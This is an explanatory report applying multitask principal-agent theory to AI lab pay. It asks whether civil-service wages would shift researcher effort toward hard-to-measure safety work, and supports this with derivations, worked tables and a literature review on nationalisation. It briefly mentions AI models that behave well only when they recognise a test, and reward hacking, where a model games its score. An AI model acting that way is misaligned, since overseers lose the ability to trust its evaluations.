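# Multitask incentive theory and hard-to-measure safety work in AI labs

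## The claim about civil servants and AI safety work

Multitask incentive theory, a part of contract economics, concerns jobs that combine several duties, where the employer can measure the results of some but not others. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that strong rewards for the measurable duties can draw effort away from the rest, and that an employer who needs both may do best to pay a flat salary. Some research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety produces results that nobody can measure well. The theory therefore offers an argument for public ownership, because staff at a state-owned AI lab would earn little extra for measurable results and so might do more of this research than staff at a private company.

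Suppose a researcher at a private lab has one free week. She could spend it adjusting the training data to raise a new model's score on a coding benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and the whole lab would see the higher score by Friday. Or she could investigate why the model behaves well in its safety tests, because a few transcripts suggest that it does so only when it recognises a test. If she looks hard and finds nothing, her manager sees the same result as if she had barely looked. If she finds a real fault and fixes it, the harm never happens, and nobody can say how large it would have been. Her lab knows how to pay her for raising the benchmark score, but it is much less clear what it could base her pay on if she does the safety investigation.

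### Teachers, test scores and fixed wages

Economists would call the lab in this story the principal, the party who wants work done. The researcher is the agent, who does the work and whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. Incentive strength is how much the agent's reward rises with each extra unit of measured output. A salesperson on a 10 per cent commission has an incentive strength of ten cents per dollar sold, while one on a fixed wage has an incentive strength of zero, because the wage does not vary with measured performance. The reward can be cash, shares or a promotion. Economists call strong incentives "high-powered" and weak ones "low-powered". A task is measured if the lab can score the result well enough to reward it, so raising the benchmark score is a measured task and chasing the odd transcripts is an unmeasured one.

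Holmström and Milgrom took their leading illustration from an American dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to focus on the test and spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and teaching students to speak and write well. The worry had some basis. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

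The 1991 model supports the opponents, under certain conditions. A teacher has limited attention to divide, so each extra hour of test drill makes an hour of essay writing a greater burden on her, in tiredness or lost evenings. The school cannot pay her directly for essay writing because it cannot measure it. But it can cut the reward for test scores, so that she gives up less pay by spending time on essay writing. If effort on the two tasks is fully interchangeable to the teacher, and the unmeasured task is essential to the school, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the school has a good, objective measure of the other task.

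The result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without extra pay, which most earlier models left out. Holmström and Milgrom suppose that a worker enjoys working up to some limit and needs incentives only to go beyond it. Below that limit, the worker does not mind how the hours are divided between tasks, so a fixed wage buys a moderate amount of work, divided as the employer asks.

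### The claim and its rival

Applied to AI, the argument needs names for two kinds of work. Capability work makes AI systems more able or more profitable. Hard-to-measure safety work is research and checking whose value nobody can score reliably at the time when the lab decides rewards. The claim then runs:

1. Private AI labs reward measurable output strongly, and most of that output is capability work.
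2. Important safety work is hard to measure.
3. The two compete for the effort of the same people.
4. A government AI lab (a state-owned body that develops frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day) would reward measurable output only weakly.
5. The effort that weaker rewards set free would go to safety work.

If all five premises are true, a government lab would do more hard-to-measure safety work than a private lab with similar staff. The argument needs every premise, and several seem open to doubt even before considering evidence. For instance, the premise that safety and capability work compete for effort assumes that one person does both. If a lab gives safety research to a separate team, a bigger bonus for the capability staff takes no hours away from that team, though it may tempt people to change teams.

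The most doubtful premise is that the freed effort would go to safety. People might instead work less. Suppose a researcher in a private lab spends 40 hours a week on capability work and 10 on hard-to-measure safety work, and that civil-service pay in a government lab would cut the capability work by 20 hours. If all 20 hours go to safety, safety work triples to 30 hours. If the researcher goes home earlier instead, safety work stays at 10 hours, but its share of the working week rises from a fifth to a third. Someone comparing the two labs by the share of time spent on safety would then think the government lab was more careful, even though its researcher did no extra safety work.

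Both predictions can be drawn from the same theory. Holmström and Milgrom write that a fixed wage may still elicit some effort, "though more may be elicited by providing positive incentives". In their example of work on someone's home, a builder paid a bonus for finishing on time works at least as long as one paid a flat fee, but puts no effort into courtesy or attention to detail. A builder paid a flat fee may work fewer hours and spend some of them on each part of the job. A flat fee can therefore lead to less total work but more unmeasured work, and the dispute is about how much of each to expect.

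Another branch of contract theory is less favourable to public employment. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), the Nobel Prize organisation's popular account of the award Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, describes a 1997 article in which Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked whether governments should run services such as prisons themselves. They considered a manager who can invest effort in raising quality or in cutting costs at the expense of quality, when no contract can specify either. A government-employed manager has little incentive to do either, because the government cannot credibly promise a reward. A private contractor has stronger incentives to do both, and usually cuts costs too much. Applied to AI, the argument about government employees gives the rival prediction that a public researcher neglects both the benchmark and the odd transcripts. The argument about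 contractors is closer to the claim, since it gives a reason to fear that strong private incentives will harm quality. In the 1997 analysis, the choice between public and private provision depends on whether weak incentives or excessive cost-cutting causes the larger loss.

The effect of a fixed salary depends largely on what people do when nobody pays them extra to do it. Derek Neal, an economist at the University of Chicago, made this point about schools in Education Next (2016). He imagined a testing scheme that leads every school to spend three weeks each spring on test practice of little lasting value. The practice displaces whatever teaching would have filled those weeks, so the loss could be great where teachers have strong professional norms and is small where little excellent teaching goes on anyway. Neal reads Holmström and Milgrom as saying that if good measures are too expensive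 to build, an employer may do best to hire people who will perform well to satisfy their own norms, and then pay them a fixed salary. On that view, a civil-service wage would protect safety research in a lab full of people who care about it but would do little in a lab where few do.

### Who wants a government lab, and who does not

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders made the proposal closest to the claim in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that if the two companies fail as investments, the United States should turn them into public agencies, running the research side like the national laboratories and the computing side like a water or power utility. Pay should be "aligned to the civil service", and employees who dislike that can go elsewhere. They object that market incentives captured two organisations whose founders had set out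 to develop AI safely. This resembles the first premise of the claim, but they justify low pay as fair to taxpayers, not as a way to redirect employees' effort. If employees who disliked the pay left, those who stayed would also be a selected group, possibly one with the norms that Neal describes.

Others want the state involved for reasons that have little to do with caution. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticises the habit of treating AI as a new atomic bomb, and notes that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. A lab with that mission could pay every researcher a flat salary and still produce little safety research, because in the 1991 model a worker on a fixed wage divides their time as the employer prefers, and this employer would prefer speed. The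 claim therefore depends on the government wanting the safety work, which none of its five premises states.

By contrast, Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that nationalisation would replace competition and experiment with political decisions about which firms and technical approaches to support. He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. The soft forms include Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company, and early talks between Trump administration officials and the companies about acquiring shares. The distinction matters here because the multitask argument depends on how a lab rewards its staff, and it would be unchanged if a state owned half of a company but left its bonuses and share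 grants alone.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by the research group Forethought, considers merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work). It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do net harm, mainly by concentrating power. Two of its smaller points bear on the claim. Competing companies have a reason to publish technical safety work, to look more responsible than their rivals, so private labs may reward some safety research. Teams inside a single project might also still race each other, so a public lab could have strong incentives that its pay scales don't reflect.

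### An established theory in a new case

No published work appears to have applied the multitask argument to AI lab staff and used it to compare private labs with government ones. The nearest application is *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the 1991 model to benchmarks, with the benchmark's designer as principal and a whole AI lab as agent. The designer chooses how much each test item counts towards the total score, and the lab works on whatever raises its score most easily. In the simplest version of the model, an item should count for more when society values the improvement and the lab can achieve it easily, and for less when the measurement is noisy. But the paper estimates social value from what workers want AI to do, which it acknowledges leaves out effects on safety. It also treats the lab as a single decision-maker, whereas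 the claim about civil servants depends on the relationship between a lab and its employees.

Two other papers treat the AI system itself as the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, used the teacher example to warn that a system trained only on the measurable part of a task may get worse at the rest. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same theory to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

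Other arguments reach something like the claim's conclusion for different reasons. A forum essay, *Should we nationalize AI development?*, proposes merging the companies into one agency, which would have less fear of a competitor and could spend relatively more time on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model that idea formally in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety, and according to the University of Chicago Harris School's summary (2026), firms devote a larger share to speed when more of them are in the race. A government project designed to put safety first could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private rivals to behave more cautiously.

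Competition between labs is a different mechanism from performance pay, and either can exist without the other. A public lab could pay large bonuses for capability results even with no rivals, or pay flat salaries while racing China. If competition is the main reason safety research gets too few resources, changing how researchers are paid would not help much.

The closest precedent on pay is the essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, which argues that AI companies should not give shares to the employees who judge how dangerous a system is. Its concern is biased judgement more than divided effort, and its remedy needs no change of ownership. People who plan for a government project don't seem to count on weak incentives to keep it safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project,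 but its recommendations for one include a board with binding authority, internal audits, protected channels for dissent and rules for when to pause.

The claim applies multitask incentive theory, which is well established, to a case where nobody has yet tried it. No frontier lab staffed by civil servants exists to compare with the private ones, so much of the evidence has to come from other occupations.

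### What a judge of the claim has to settle

The questions below follow the order of the argument. A clear "no" to an early one would make some of the later ones idle.

1. Under what conditions does the theory imply that a weaker reward for one task raises effort on another?
2. When the reward weakens, how much of the withdrawn effort moves to the unrewarded task, and how much disappears?
3. Which work in an AI lab can managers score, and does the most important safety work fall outside it?
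4. How strongly do private labs reward measurable output, counting shares and promotion as well as salary?
5. How weak would the incentives in a government lab be, once promotion, outside job offers and political deadlines enter the account?
6. In other kinds of work, have rewards for measured tasks drawn effort away from unmeasured ones?
7. How much do people work when rewards are weak, and what do they choose to work on?
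8. Could a private lab protect the same research at lower cost, for example by giving it to separate staff?

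## How the multitask model of incentives works

The 1991 model extends an older one in which the agent has a single task. In the older model, an employer limits rewards for good results only because results depend partly on luck. The multitask model adds a second reason to limit them, which can justify a flat salary even when luck plays no part.

### One task and the cost of risk

Suppose the researcher in the opening example works only on raising benchmark scores. Her score x equals her effort e plus a random term ε, which covers whatever she doesn't control, such as a failed training run or a set of test problems that happens to suit the model. The lab pays her αx + β, where β is a salary and α is the incentive strength.

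Effort has a private cost to her, c(e), which expresses tiredness and lost evenings in money. She works until one more unit of effort costs her as much as it earns, so c′(e) = α, and a higher α gets more effort. But a higher α also makes her pay vary more with luck. If the noise has variance σ², her pay has variance α²σ². In this model, she would accept a certain sum that is ½rα²σ² less than her average pay, where r measures how much she dislikes risk. The lab has to make up that amount in her salary, or she will work elsewhere.

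The best α balances the extra effort against the extra risk. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the solution when each unit of effort produces a dollar of output:

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

The term c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of her effort rises as she works more. If it is small, she responds strongly to a bonus, which justifies exposing her to more risk. With rσ² = 0.2 and c″ = 1, α is about 0.83, so she keeps 83 cents of each extra dollar she produces. If the variance of the score, σ², were five times as large, α would fall to 0.5. If there were no noise, or if she did not mind risk, α would be 1.

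The one-task model implies that jobs with less predictable results should have weaker bonuses, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that research had found no convincing relationship of that kind, and that in a range of occupations the data suggested the opposite. The model also doesn't easily explain why so many employers pay fixed salaries when they have good measures of output. Holmström and Milgrom called this a puzzle and added a second task to the model to explain it.

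### Adding a task that nobody can measure

The researcher now also has the odd transcripts to investigate. Let t₁ be her effort on the measured task, raising the score, and t₂ her effort on the unmeasured task, investigating the transcripts. The lab gains B(t₁, t₂) from her work, and she bears a private cost C(t₁, t₂). The only signal is x = t₁ + ε, and her pay is still αx + β. The lab does not need to observe B.

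Subscripts on B and C stand for derivatives. B₁ is what the lab gains from one more unit of measured effort, and C₂ is what one more unit of unmeasured effort costs the researcher. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the cost of an additional unit of each task rises as she does more of it. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of the next unit on the other. When it is positive, the tasks draw on the same energy, which is called effort substitution. When it is negative, each task makes the other easier, as might happen if adjusting the training data taught her where to look for the strange behaviour.

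The researcher chooses her efforts so that

C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

She works on the score until the burden of another unit of work equals the pay for it. Work on the transcripts earns nothing, so she continues only until another unit would be a burden.

To find the best α, we work out how a small increase in α changes t₁ and t₂. Both conditions must still hold after the increase. For the second to hold, t₂ must change by −C₁₂/C₂₂ for each unit she adds to t₁. The first condition then implies that t₁ rises by 1/D for each unit added to α, where D = C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂.

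The lab and the researcher together have a surplus of B − C − ½rσ²α². (The salary β drops out, because it only moves money between them.) An extra unit of t₁ adds B₁ − α to this surplus, since its cost to her is α. The change in t₂ that comes with it takes away B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, and saves her nothing because C₂ is zero. The higher α also adds rσ²α to the cost of risk. At the best α the gains and losses cancel:

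(B₁ − α − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / D = rσ²α

Rearranging gives Holmström and Milgrom's formula:

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the value of another unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator corrects for risk as before, except that the researcher can now adjust her other task when her pay changes. If C₁₂ is zero, the formula reduces to the one-task formula, B₁/(1 + rσ²C₁₁). The lab should then ignore the transcripts when it sets the bonus, however much it cares about them, because the bonus doesn't affect them.

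The formula has a separate term for how the two tasks interact in the researcher's own costs, but not for whether they complement each other in what they produce. Safety findings might make a new model easier to sell, for instance, but that interaction is part of B. So someone applying the formula to a lab has to know how one kind of work affects a researcher's willingness to do the other, which is harder to find out than whether both are useful.

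### Working the formula with numbers

If C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, C₁₂ = k, B₁ = 1 and rσ² = 0.2, the formula becomes α = (1 − kB₂) / (1 + 0.2(1 − k²)). Here k is the substitution rate, the share of effort withdrawn from the measured task that moves to the unmeasured one. The cost function has the same shape as the one in *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015), a study of bonuses and competition for talent.

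| k | B₂ | Top line | Bottom line | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.15 | −0.43 |
| 0 | any value | 1 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| −0.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.182 | 1.35 |

(Some scanned copies of the article lose the square on C₁₂, which would turn the 0.43 in the first row into 0.45.)

In the first row the lab values the two tasks equally, and competition between them cuts the best reward to about half of its one-task level. Very little of that cut comes from risk. If the benchmark measured her effort perfectly, so that σ² was zero, the best α would still be 0.5. In the second row the transcripts are worth twice as much as the score, and the best reward is zero with or without noise.

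The negative reward in the third row means docking her pay when the score goes up. That would be hard to put into practice, since she could avoid the penalty by spoiling her own results. Holmström and Milgrom point out that if an agent can freely lower measured performance, the employer may do best to offer no reward at all. Zero is therefore the right reward in a range of cases, not only when the top line equals zero.

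The advice reverses in the last row, where work on the score makes the transcripts easier to investigate. The lab should then pay her more for the score than the score is worth, because the bonus also leads her to do some unmeasured work. Two labs that care equally about safety could therefore have good reason to pay in opposite ways if capability work tires out safety researchers at one lab but informs them at the other.

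B₂ is the value of the unmeasured work to whoever sets the pay. Suppose k is 0.5 and the public would put B₂ at 2, while a company that bears only part of the harm from a bad model puts it at 0.5. The public would want α to be zero, and the company would choose 0.65. The company's choice would be sensible given what it wants, and a government lab with the same priorities would have reason to pay the same way.

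The formula applies only if the researcher puts some effort into both tasks. If she has stopped looking at transcripts altogether, the bonus can't draw effort away from them, and the best reward rises back to 0.83. A lab would have to compare the two arrangements as wholes, and might find that, by its own accounting, it does better to abandon the unmeasured task and pay well for the measured one.

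### When a fixed wage is best

The argument for a fixed wage in Proposition 1 of the 1991 article requires no calculation of slopes. It rests on three assumptions, which Holmström and Milgrom stated for a builder working on someone's home but which also apply to the researcher.

1. Effort is perfectly substitutable, so her cost C depends only on her total hours.
2. The unmeasured task is essential. If she does none of it, her work is worth nothing to the lab, however high the score.
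3. She likes working up to some number of hours, written t̄. Her cost falls until she reaches t̄ and rises afterwards.

Under a fixed wage, she works t̄ hours and divides them as the lab asks, because she is indifferent to how they are split. The best division includes some of each task, so B is positive. The surplus is B − C(t̄), and she bears no risk.

If the lab offers any bonus for the score, only hours spent on the score earn her extra money, though hours on the transcripts tire her just as much. She spends all her time on the score, and B falls to zero. She also works past t̄, so her cost is higher than under the fixed wage. The surplus is therefore below −C(t̄), and the lab and the researcher together lose at least the whole value of her work.

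If the lab penalises high scores instead, she stops working on the score and spends t̄ hours on the transcripts. The lab could get the same division of her time under a fixed wage by asking for it, without exposing her to risk. So a penalty can't do better than the fixed wage either, which completes the proof.

The result holds even if the researcher is indifferent to risk and the benchmark measures her effort perfectly. Unlike the one-task model, it does not depend on noise or risk aversion, so the weakness of the evidence linking risk to pay does not count against it.

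The result is also extreme. In this version, a one-cent bonus removes all the unmeasured work, because the researcher is otherwise indifferent between the two tasks. Few people are that indifferent, and with a substitution rate of 0.5 the response is gradual. The proof is best read as showing which way the reward should move as tasks become closer substitutes, and how far it could move.

The second assumption can be weaker. A lab that did no hard-to-measure safety work might still have something valuable to sell. Holmström and Milgrom's next proposition covers an employee whose two tasks produce separate benefits that add together. A fixed wage is again best if a moderate amount of both tasks is worth more than an ideal amount of either one alone. Suppose the best division of a fixed-wage week is worth 120 to the lab, and a bonus would produce a longer week of pure benchmark work worth 100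 after subtracting the researcher's extra strain. The lab should pay the fixed wage. If it valued the safety work less, and the best division was worth only 90, it should pay the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom add that with a more general cost function, the employee's commission need not be exactly zero.

The third assumption is harder to give up. If all work were unpleasant from the first minute, a researcher on a fixed wage would do nothing, and one offered a bonus would do only benchmark work. When the other task is essential, benchmark work alone is worth nothing, so no contract would make the job worth creating. Earlier models could leave out unpaid effort because it doesn't change the best contract for a one-task job, but in the multitask model it is the only source of unmeasured work.

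It also matters that she is indifferent to how she divides her hours. If she enjoys watching a score climb and finds transcripts tedious, a fixed wage removes her financial reason to neglect the transcripts, but she still prefers the other work. The lab would then need to supervise her, persuade her or hire different staff. If she found the transcripts fascinating, a lab that wanted more capability work would have the opposite problem.

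Even with a rough measure of the previously unmeasured task, a firm may have to keep the rewards for both tasks low. Holmström considers a salesperson whose sales the firm can count exactly, but whose effect on its reputation it can judge only from customer complaints. If the two tasks are perfect substitutes and both matter, the firm must reward them at the same rate, or the salesperson will drop the one that pays less. That rate has to be low because the reputation measure is so noisy that rewarding it strongly would expose the salesperson to too much risk. Similarly, noisy safety metrics limit how strongly an AI lab can reward capability work, and better metrics would let it raise the rewards for both safety and capability work.

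### A measure that counts the wrong things

In the model so far, the score is an accurate but incomplete record of what the researcher does. George Baker showed in a 1992 article that a reward should also be weaker when the measure is distorted, that is, when she can raise it by actions that don't raise what it is meant to measure. Holmström gives a version with two activities. Let e₁ be genuine improvement to a model and e₂ be training it on problems that resemble the test. The score counts both, so x = e₁ + e₂, but only the first has any value, so B = e₁.

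Suppose each activity has a separate cost equal to half the square of the effort put into it, and there is no noise or risk aversion. For any α, the researcher sets e₁ = α and e₂ = α. The surplus is the value of the genuine work minus the cost of both activities, or α − α². It reaches its maximum of ¼ when α is ½. With an undistorted score, the best α would be 1 and the surplus would be ½. The surplus is smaller here because some of her effort goes into work that is of no use to anyone, and the lab has to compensate her for it.

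In Baker's original version, the agent makes only one kind of effort but learns something about the circumstances before choosing how hard to work. The agent then works hardest when effort will most affect the measure, which may not be when the work matters most. Holmström and Milgrom note that their model covers this case if effort in each set of circumstances counts as a separate task.

Holmström uses the American bank Wells Fargo as an example of distortion at its worst. The bank checked its branch managers' sales every day and rewarded them for selling more products to each customer. Some opened accounts customers had not asked for. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties and damaged its reputation.

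Distortion and effort substitution are separate reasons to weaken a reward. In the two-activity example, genuine improvement and test practice don't compete for effort, so cutting α reduces both without moving effort to anything else. A lab that weakened its rewards for benchmark scores could therefore eliminate much of the gaming without getting any more safety research.

### Linear pay, one period and known costs

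The model assumes that pay rises in a straight line with the score. James Mirrlees had shown that when noise follows a bell curve, an employer can in theory do better by paying a flat sum unless the result is disastrous, and then punishing severely. A diligent worker almost never produces a disastrous result, so the threat motivates her while exposing her to almost no risk.

Holmström calls this solution extremely unrealistic and explains that it works only because the agent in the model has so few choices. Real salespeople with a monthly target can see how they are doing, and move sales into the next month once they have hit the target or know they will miss it. Under a linear commission, the next sale always pays the same, so they gain nothing by delaying it. *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) proved that linear pay is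 the best scheme for certain agents who adjust their effort as they go. The proof requires, among other things, that an agent's attitude to risk does not change as she gets richer.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) defends linear pay on other grounds. It considers an employer who knows the average result that each level of effort produces, but not how results scatter around that average. For any contract, some linear contract does at least as well in the worst case, because expected pay under a linear contract depends only on the average result, not on the scatter. The paper allows for many tasks, but in the main set-up each has its own signal, so the result is less informative about a task with no signal.

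In some extensions, α is no longer a single constant. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) limits the agent's losses. The best incentive strength then rises over the life of the contract and reaches the original model's level only at the end. Promotions and share grants are even less like a commission paid at a constant rate, because much of their value can depend on a single decision or date.

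The model also assumes that the agent chooses her efforts only once. Holmström and Milgrom thought it best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admitted that they also applied it to cases it fit less well. Safety work may take longer than that to show its value, and a lab that employs someone for years can use judgement as well as scores. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) study an employer who promises to reward good work that no contract could specify. The promise is credible only if the employer would lose a valuable relationship by breaking it. Better objective measures can strengthen such promises by making the relationship worth more, or undermine them by giving the employer a good fallback if it breaks them. A research director whose staff trust her might therefore reward a careful search of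 the transcripts that found nothing, which she can't do in the 1991 model.

Economists have done less to model how an agent divides effort among tasks over time. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) includes a model of an investor who can't see which approaches an entrepreneur is trying, and its author knows of no earlier dynamic version of the 1991 multitask problem.

Finally, the formula assumes that the employer knows the agent's costs. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, suppose that one task is easier for her and that only she knows which. No openly announced linear scheme, or menu of such schemes, can then get both types of agent to work on both tasks. Keeping the weights secret can help, because a cautious agent who doesn't know which task will earn more will do some of each. But this requires a score for both tasks,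 so it doesn't help when one of them can't be measured.

The employer may also be unsure how talented the agent is. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, workers do the unmeasured task only out of intrinsic motivation, without extra pay, and firms can't tell talented applicants from the rest. Large bonuses appeal most to people who expect to earn them, so firms competing for talent raise bonuses above the level that best balances the two tasks. An employer with no rivals instead gives its less talented staff incentives that are too weak. Total welfare is highest at an intermediate level of competition. Firms in a competitive labour market may therefore pay larger bonuses than the 1991 formula would give, even when they understand that bonuses draw effort away from the unmeasured task.

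## Working out whether weaker rewards shift effort or reduce it

A researcher responds to the reward she is offered, whether her employer chose it carefully or took it from a civil-service pay scale. We can therefore judge the claim about government labs without finding the best value of α, by working out how she spends her time when α falls. That depends on the substitution rate k and on how much of each task she would do without extra pay.

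### Solving for both kinds of effort

Let t₁ now stand for capability work, which raises the score, and t₂ for hard-to-measure safety work, such as investigating the odd transcripts. Suppose her private cost is

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁·t₂ − m₁·t₁ − m₂·t₂

The first part makes each task more tiring the more she does of it. The k term is the interaction between the two tasks, as before, with k between −1 and 1. The last two terms are her intrinsic motivation, which is worth m₁ per unit of capability work and m₂ per unit of safety work, on the same scale as α. If safety work were her only task, she would do m₂ units of it on a fixed wage. Bénabou and Tirole leave out the m₁ term, which allows for people who also enjoy making models stronger.

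As before, she sets C₁ = α and C₂ = 0, which gives two equations:

t₁ + k·t₂ = α + m₁

t₂ + k·t₁ = m₂

From the second, t₂ = m₂ − k·t₁. Putting that into the first and solving gives

t₁ = (α + m₁ − k·m₂) / (1 − k²)

t₂ = (m₂ − k(α + m₁)) / (1 − k²)

Each unit that the lab takes off α lowers capability effort by 1/(1 − k²) and raises safety effort by k/(1 − k²). So for every unit of capability effort she gives up, she adds k units of safety effort. Her total effort falls by 1/(1 + k) for each unit off α. This is positive for any permitted k, so a weaker reward always reduces total effort. When k is between 0 and 1, she does more safety work but less work overall.

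These solutions hold only while she does some of both tasks. If k(α + m₁) is larger than m₂, capability work leaves her too tired to want to do any safety work, so she sets t₂ = 0 and t₁ = α + m₁.

### The effect of a large cut

Suppose a private lab sets α at 1 and a government lab sets it at 0.2. Let m₁ be 0.5, so she would do a little capability work for its own sake. Each cell below gives the private lab's figure first, then the government lab's.

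| k | m₂ | Capability effort | Safety effort | Total effort | Safety ÷ capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 → 0.27 | 0.33 → 0.87 | 1.67 → 1.13 | 0.25 → 3.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 → 0.70 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 2.50 → 1.70 | 0.67 → 1.43 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 1.98 → 1.10 | 1.59 → 1.33 | 3.57 → 2.43 | 0.81 → 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.50 → 0.67 | 0 → 0.07 | 1.50 → 0.73 | 0 → 0.10 |

The first row is the case supporters of the claim have in mind. She gives up 1.07 units of capability work and adds 0.53 units of safety work, so her safety work more than doubles even though she works about a third less overall. With k at zero, the cut only reduces effort. With k at −0.3, she does less of both kinds of work, because capability work was making the safety work easier.

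In the last row, only 0.07 of the 0.83 units of lost effort move to safety work, although k is 0.5 again and we might expect half to move. Because her motivation for safety is weaker here, she does no safety work at the private lab and doesn't start until α drops below m₂/k − m₁, which is 0.3. Cutting α from 1 to 0.3 only shortens her hours. A lab that halved its rewards would see people work less without doing any more safety work, and might reasonably conclude that the theory was wrong. If it switched to a fixed wage, she would do 0.2 units of safety work.

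A high k is also not desirable in itself, because after the cut she does less safety work when k is 0.5 (0.87 units) than when k is zero (1 unit). The gain in the first row is large because strong rewards at the private lab had reduced her safety work so much.

The claim's final premise, that the freed effort would go to safety, is stronger than necessary, because the claim requires only a positive k and enough motivation to start. But the gain is small when k is small. With k at 0.1 and m₂ at 1, safety effort rises from 0.86 to 0.94, which might not justify setting up a state-owned lab.

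In the nearest formal comparison of public and private employers, weaker incentives again both shift effort and reduce it. *Working in Public and Private Firms* (Corneo and Rob, 2001) models workers who divide their effort between an individual task, which the firm can observe, and a cooperative task, which it can't observe but which the workers enjoy. The private firm maximises profit, while the public firm maximises profit plus its workers' well-being. The public firm chooses weaker incentives, and its workers put in less effort in total but more on cooperation. Its output may be higher or lower than the private firm's.

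That result gives the claim some support, but the two firms would choose the same incentives if all the workers had the same tastes. The public firm weakens its incentives because it cares about its workers' enjoyment, and the workers who most enjoy cooperation gain from having more time for it. A government lab run this way would get more of whatever unmeasured work its staff liked, which might be safety research or might be long discussions of model architecture.

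### Motivation for each task

Because α and m₁ appear in the solutions only as a sum, the researcher's enjoyment of capability work has the same effect as a bonus for it. *Performance Pay and Multiple Tasks* (Grepperud and Pedersen, 2022) finds the same equivalence in a more general version of the 1991 model, in which workers can have inner motivation for both tasks. If a government lab cut α from 1 to 0.2 but hired people whose m₁ was 1.3 instead of 0.5, it would get the same work as the private lab.

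Grepperud and Pedersen contrast a professor with a nurse. The professor loves research, which an employer can verify, and cares less for teaching, which it can't. The nurse cares about looking after patients, which is hard to verify, and puts up with the paperwork. Someone who went into AI because she likes building stronger models resembles the professor. With m₁ = 1, m₂ = 0.5 and k = 0.5, she does no safety work at the private lab, at the government lab, or even on a fixed wage. The claim is much more plausible for staff who resemble the nurse.

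A lab can also raise m₂ directly, for instance by hiring people who care about safety. In the table's first row, raising m₂ from 1 to 1.4 at the private lab would increase safety effort to 0.87, the same as cutting α by 0.8. But capability effort would fall only to 1.07, compared with 0.27 under the cut in α. An employer that wanted both kinds of work would much prefer to change who it hires, if it could tell which candidates care about safety.

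All of this treats m₁ and m₂ as fixed, but a bonus could change how people feel about the work itself. *Job Design, Learning & Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) models people who enjoy their work partly because they learn from it. In that model, incentive pay leaves intrinsic motivation intact and moves effort away from learning and towards output. That is close to the assumption that m₁ and m₂ are fixed, but evidence on how people behave under weak rewards bears on whether that assumption holds.

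### What managers ask for

In the solutions above, the lab's managers influence the researcher only through α. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof about fixed wages, which corresponds to k = 1 and m₁ = m₂, the managers decide how she spends her whole day.

Under a fixed wage on these terms, managers control the researcher's time, and she does safety work only if they ask for it. In the earlier example, she spends 40 hours a week on capability work and 10 on safety work at a private lab. If a government lab gets a 40-hour week out of her for a flat salary, a director who wants an even split gets 20 hours of safety work. A director with a launch date to meet might ask for 38 hours on the new model, leaving 2 for safety, a fifth of what she did at the private lab. Political pressure on managers could therefore matter more than the pay scale.

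In the proof, managers lose that control as soon as there is any bonus. Real people respond less sharply, but the proof is still a reason to be careful about assuming that civil servants who earn little extra for results behave as if they were on a fixed wage, particularly if the extra is a promotion that depends on shipping models.

Most labs probably fall between the two versions of the model, with researchers who have some preferences of their own and also some wish to do what a respected manager wants. We can count that wish as part of m₂ when the manager asks for safety work, and as part of m₁ when the manager asks for capability work. With the numbers in the table's last row, a request that added 0.6 to m₂ would turn an increase of 0.07 units into a final level of 0.87.

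### What would make k high or low in a lab

Nobody appears to have estimated k for an AI lab. Doing so would require a lab to change its rewards and record what happened to both kinds of work. Nobody can measure one of them well, though researchers could at least record hours. Economists have measured similar substitution in other jobs, but for AI labs we have to reason from what the two kinds of work have in common.

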